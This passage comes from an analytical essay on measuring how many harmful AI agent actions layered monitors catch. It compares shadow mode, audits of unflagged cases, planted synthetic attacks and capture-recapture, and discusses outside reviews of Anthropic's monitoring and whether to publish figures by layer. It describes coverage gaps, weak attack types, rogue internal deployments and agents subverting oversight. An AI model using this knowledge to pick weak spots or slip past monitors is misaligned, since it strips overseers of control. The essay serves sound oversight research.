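A further problem is that later layers examine only what earlier layers pass on. The monitor in this example has judged 278 actions and has no recorded verdict on the other 9,722, which include 20 bad ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts with the same gap, because Claude examined only what a simple scan passed on. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so it also serves as a small test with known bad cases. But even if those four were typical, finding them all would show only that recall was at least about 47% (the lower 95% confidence limit). They probably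 weren't typical, because all four came from evaluations that the same outside partner had built.

### Comparing layers on flagged cases

Suppose two layers both judge every case, and reviewers check every case that either one flags. The reviewers then know how many bad cases both layers caught and how many only one of them caught. They don't know the number of joint misses, so they don't know B, the total number of bad cases. They can still compare the layers, because B cancels:

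first layer's recall ÷ second layer's recall = [(both + only first) ÷ B] ÷ [(both + only second) ÷ B] = (both + only first) ÷ (both + only second)

Schatzkin, Connor and colleagues (1987) used this result to compare screening tests when doctors could not give everyone a definitive diagnosis. Even if Anthropic had not counted the 110 dangerous commands that both its testers and its classifier missed, it could have calculated that the classifier's recall was about 6.6 times the testers' (937 ÷ 143), and that adding the testers would increase recall by 0.6% relative to the classifier alone (943 ÷ 937). The same cancellation works for false-positive rates. The invented filter raises 198 false alarms and the monitor 99, so the filter's rate is twice as high, however many harmless actions there were.

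These ratios are enough to choose between two versions of a layer, but they don't show how good either one is. If the testers and the classifier had jointly missed 9,000 commands instead of 110, the ratio would still have been 6.6, but the classifier's recall would have been only 9.4% and the testers' 1.4%.

The method also fails if one layer receives only what the other passes on. In the invented example, dividing the monitor's 72 confirmed actions by the filter's 80 catches gives 90%, which is the monitor's conditional recall on the filter's catches. This figure makes the monitor look worse than the filter, although the monitor's stand-alone recall is higher.

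### Running every layer silently

A developer can fix that problem by running every layer on a random sample of traffic and recording the extra verdicts without acting on them, which engineers often call shadow mode. Within the sample, the monitor also evaluates the actions that the filter would have dropped, so the ratio of recalls is valid. The developer can also see which bad cases the monitor would have caught if they had reached it.

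Running the monitor on a million actions may be cheap. At the invented price of one cent per action, it would cost $10,000. If one action in 10,000 is bad, that sample contains about 100 bad ones, enough for a rough comparison. Paying people to check the flags costs far more. The filter and the monitor together flag 2.7% of harmless actions, so reviewers would have about 27,000 false alarms to read, which would take more than 2,200 hours at five minutes each. Reading a random tenth of the flags would reduce the work to about 230 hours but leave only nine or ten bad cases to count.

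A human review layer is harder to run silently than a software layer. Reviewers have to read the sampled cases in addition to their usual ones, and may read them less carefully if they can tell that their answers won't affect anything.

The developer should also draw the sample from the agents' own records instead of from the traffic that reaches the monitors. During its March assessment of Anthropic, METR found a flaw that misclassified some of the traffic from internal agents and made the monitors much less likely to examine it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A sample of monitored traffic would have left out most of the misclassified traffic, even if the developer had run every layer on the sample.

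Even a perfect sample leaves the joint misses uncounted, because reviewers still check only the cases that at least one layer flagged.

### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

The direct way to look for joint misses is to read a random sample of the cases that no layer flagged, but the sample has to be large. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of these cases and finds no misses. If one in 1,000 were a miss, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore can't rule out miss rates below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

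The effect of that rate on recall depends on how many bad actions the system catches. If the system catches 100 bad actions and leaves a million actions unflagged, a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 misses and a recall of 9%. The same clean audit is also consistent with no misses and a recall of 100%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to show that no more than 11 of the million unflagged actions are bad. That would take a clean audit of about 270,000 actions, or 22,500 hours of reading at five minutes each.

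When an audit does find missed actions, the count has to be scaled up to all the unflagged actions. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 of the 9,722 actions that the invented filter left unflagged and finds two bad ones. Each represents about 9.7 unflagged actions, so the filter probably missed about 19. With its 80 known catches, its estimated recall is 80 ÷ 99, or about 80%. Counting only the two misses found would overstate recall as 80 ÷ 82, or 98%. The scaled estimate is still imprecise, since finding two bad actions is compatible with a recall anywhere from about 53% to 97%.

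Auditors can save time by reading more of the cases where they expect misses, such as those that scored just below the monitor's cutoff, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But if they read only 3,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring cases out of a million unflagged ones, they learn nothing about the other 990,000. Scores may also be little help in choosing cases, because METR found that its monitors rarely gave intermediate scores.

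Auditors also miss bad cases. If an auditor recognises only half of the bad cases they read, an audit of 3,000 cases that finds none can't rule out a rate of one in 500. A human auditor is likely to do badly, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and bad cases should be rarest among those that no layer flagged.

### Planting known bad cases

Airports can measure recall without searching for threats that screeners missed. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag and then learns that the threat was artificial. Since the airport knows how many threats it inserted, it can calculate the share that screeners caught during their normal work.

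A developer can do the same by inserting synthetic attacks into the stream of real transcripts and recording which layer each one reaches. The table shows invented results for one month with 200 synthetic attacks.

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Examined by the filter | 180 | 90% |
| Flagged by the filter | 144 | 80% |
| Confirmed by the monitor | 130 | 90% |
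| Escalated by a reviewer | 104 | 80% |

The system catches 104 of 200 attacks, or 52%. No stage looks very bad on its own, but together they miss almost half of the attacks. GovAI asks companies to report a shorter version of this table: the share of agents' outputs that monitors examine, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long the process takes. In the example, 65% of attacks reach a reviewer, who escalates 80% of them, which again gives 52%. These figures would show whether people or software caused most of the misses, but not how the software's misses were split between the filter and the monitor.

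The table doesn't give the monitor's stand-alone recall either, because 56 of the attacks never reached it. The developer can measure this by also running the monitor silently on all 200 planted cases.

Planting works only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Testing auto mode only on synthetic leaks, for example, would have overstated its recall, because it missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic leaks. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, for instance from artificial-looking file names. The company can check this by asking them afterwards which cases they thought were planted.

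Planting also raises the base rate of bad cases, which probably makes reviewers more alert. That alertness is a good reason to plant cases, but the measured recall then applies only while the planting continues. Reviewers may also dismiss a real attack as another test, so they should have to report every suspicious case before anyone tells them whether it was planted.

Even a large company would have trouble testing the last layer on enough attacks to measure its recall precisely. If Anthropic planted one attack a week among the 50 or so transcripts its researchers were reading each week in April, attacks would make up about 2% of what the researchers read, and after a year they would have judged 52. If they caught 42 of those, their recall would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 89%.

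### Estimating misses from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch later. If a tenth of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Software engineers have borrowed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after two people have inspected the same code. For two monitoring layers that judge the same cases, the formula is:

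estimated bad cases = (first layer's catches × second layer's catches) ÷ cases that both caught

This method is attractive because nobody has to read any unflagged cases. Anthropic's study of paid testers is a good test of it because Anthropic knew the true number of dangerous commands. The classifier caught 937, the testers caught 143, and 137 were caught by both, so the formula gives 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. Together the two layers caught 943, which leaves an estimated 35 that both missed. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and both layers missed 110 of them.

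The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the layers catch cases independently. The classifier blocked 95.8% of the commands that the testers refused, and the formula in effect applies that rate to the commands they approved, but the classifier blocked only 87.9% of those. Some commands were probably easy for both layers to recognise, which inflated the overlap. The hardest commands, which neither layer caught, don't appear in the formula.

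Even this weak dependence (a correlation of about 0.09) made the method undercount the joint misses by two thirds. The usual 95% confidence interval does not reveal the error, because it accounts for chance but not for dependence. It runs from about 947 to 1,009, which excludes the true total.

The same error appears in other data. The estimated number of cases that both layers miss equals the number that only the first layer caught times the number that only the second caught, divided by the number that both caught. The table compares this estimate with the actual numbers.

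| | Both caught | Only one caught | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter and monitor | 72 | 8 and 13 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Testers and classifier | 137 | 6 and 800 | 35 | 110 |
| Norwegian mammogram readers | 2,327 | 697 in total | at most 52 | up to 735 |

Even if only a quarter of the 735 Norwegian cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, there would be about 184 joint misses, more than three times the estimate.

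When layers complement each other, capture-recapture overestimates their joint misses instead. In the earlier example, the two layers with opposite strengths both missed seven of every 100 bad cases, but capture-recapture would estimate that they both missed 40. A developer who doesn't know how the layers' misses are related therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. If there is good evidence that the layers tend to miss the same cases, the estimate works as a rough minimum, which is useful when it is already alarmingly high.

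Adding a third layer is of limited help. The usual three-layer method estimates the overlap between each pair of layers, but it has to assume that the overlap between two layers is the same whether or not the third caught the case. Systems C and D, the invented three-layer systems in which every pairwise correlation was zero, violate that assumption. The method estimates no joint misses for system C, which had 25. System D had no joint misses, but the formula divides by zero and gives no finite estimate.

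### What outside reviewers ask for

A company that measures its own layers chooses the planted cases, draws the audit sample and decides what to publish. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. For internal agent monitoring, they want evaluators to examine whether monitors adequately cover consequential activity, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour and whether people review the flags properly. These questions correspond to coverage, recall and the performance of the last layer, human review.

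Access like this would let an evaluator draw the audit sample or plant cases without warning the people who review them. It can also help before any formal test begins. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the set of transcripts that its first search had left out.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilots so far have been much smaller. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, which is a good way to find weaknesses but doesn't measure recall on ordinary traffic. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much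 of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators begin with a developer's specific claims about safety and try to verify or falsify them. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this approach to monitors in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), which sets out six claims to test. The first is that monitors run in all the settings where the company uses its agents internally. The second is that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, roughly an AI system operating inside the company without its normal safeguards. The third is that the monitors themselves are trusted.

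The tests of auto mode showed that separating coverage from detection is useful. But both claims concern the monitoring as a whole, and a company could satisfy the second with one good monitor and several useless ones. An evaluator testing the second claim should therefore record every layer's verdict on every test case, which takes little extra work and shows how much depends on the best layer. The claim about trust is also relevant to joint misses. As monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a flaw in one model could affect the agent and several of its monitors at once.

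Apollo Research is piloting part of this programme. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether related reasoning would be detectable. Most of this concerns the models' behaviour rather than how often monitors catch it, so the pilot may produce no recall figures.

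Whoever measures recall will have to repeat the measurement for new models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests of new models. A recall figure for one generation of agents may therefore be too high for the next.

### What METR learned from withheld examples

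Anthropic issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In one section, Anthropic argues, among other things, that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", and an appendix describes its internal monitoring and how the company evaluated it. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

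METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

This was a fairly light review. It relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so the reviewers could not sample unflagged transcripts or plant their own attacks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

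### Whether to publish figures by layer

Developers can object that adversaries can use detailed figures to find a system's weak points. In the invented system that caught 99% of type P, 96% of type Q and 40% of type R, an adversary without these figures who picked a type at random would get through about 22% of the time. One who had read them would pick type R and get through 60% of the time.

But those figures are broken down by type of attack. An adversary who saw only the stand-alone recalls of the three layers (89.5%, 56.5% and 44.3%) could not tell that type R is the weak spot. They could tell which layer is most worth disabling, though they could often guess without the figures that the most capable monitor matters most. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing recall by type than against publishing it by layer.

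The value of keeping recall secret also depends on whether adversaries can experiment. Anyone with access to Claude Code can try commands against auto mode and see what it blocks, so secrecy offers limited protection there. An agent working inside a company may get only one attempt before somebody shuts it down. Publishing a weakness would give that agent information it can't safely get by experimenting, and public reports may end up in the text that companies use to train later models.

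For internal monitors, there is a reasonable case for giving the most sensitive figures only to assessors. Some confidential reporting already exists. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The drawback is that everyone else has to rely on the assessors' judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, argues against this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that competing companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail to copy. Outside scientists also need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving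 quickly. Finally, publishing evidence makes it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator unnoticed. Cotra accepts that transparency has limits. The METR report described its methods but left out the prompts and the code.

METR's October review supports her argument, because the withheld examples made the reviewers' opinion less favourable to the company. One case can't show that companies usually withhold unfavourable evidence, but the review shows that an assessor can tell the public whether withheld material favours the company without publishing it.

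Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and having evaluators state whether any redactions were material to their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had similar terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. If monitoring reports had such terms, a company could withhold the type of attack that its layers miss most often, but readers would still know that something important was missing.

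These arrangements make it hard to justify withholding simple counts of what each layer caught. Figures for particular types of attack are more sensitive, but delaying their publication may be enough protection. Before publishing the miss rates for auto mode's classifier, for example, Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that Apollo Research had shared. A delay doesn't remove all the risk, since the stronger version still missed some attacks.
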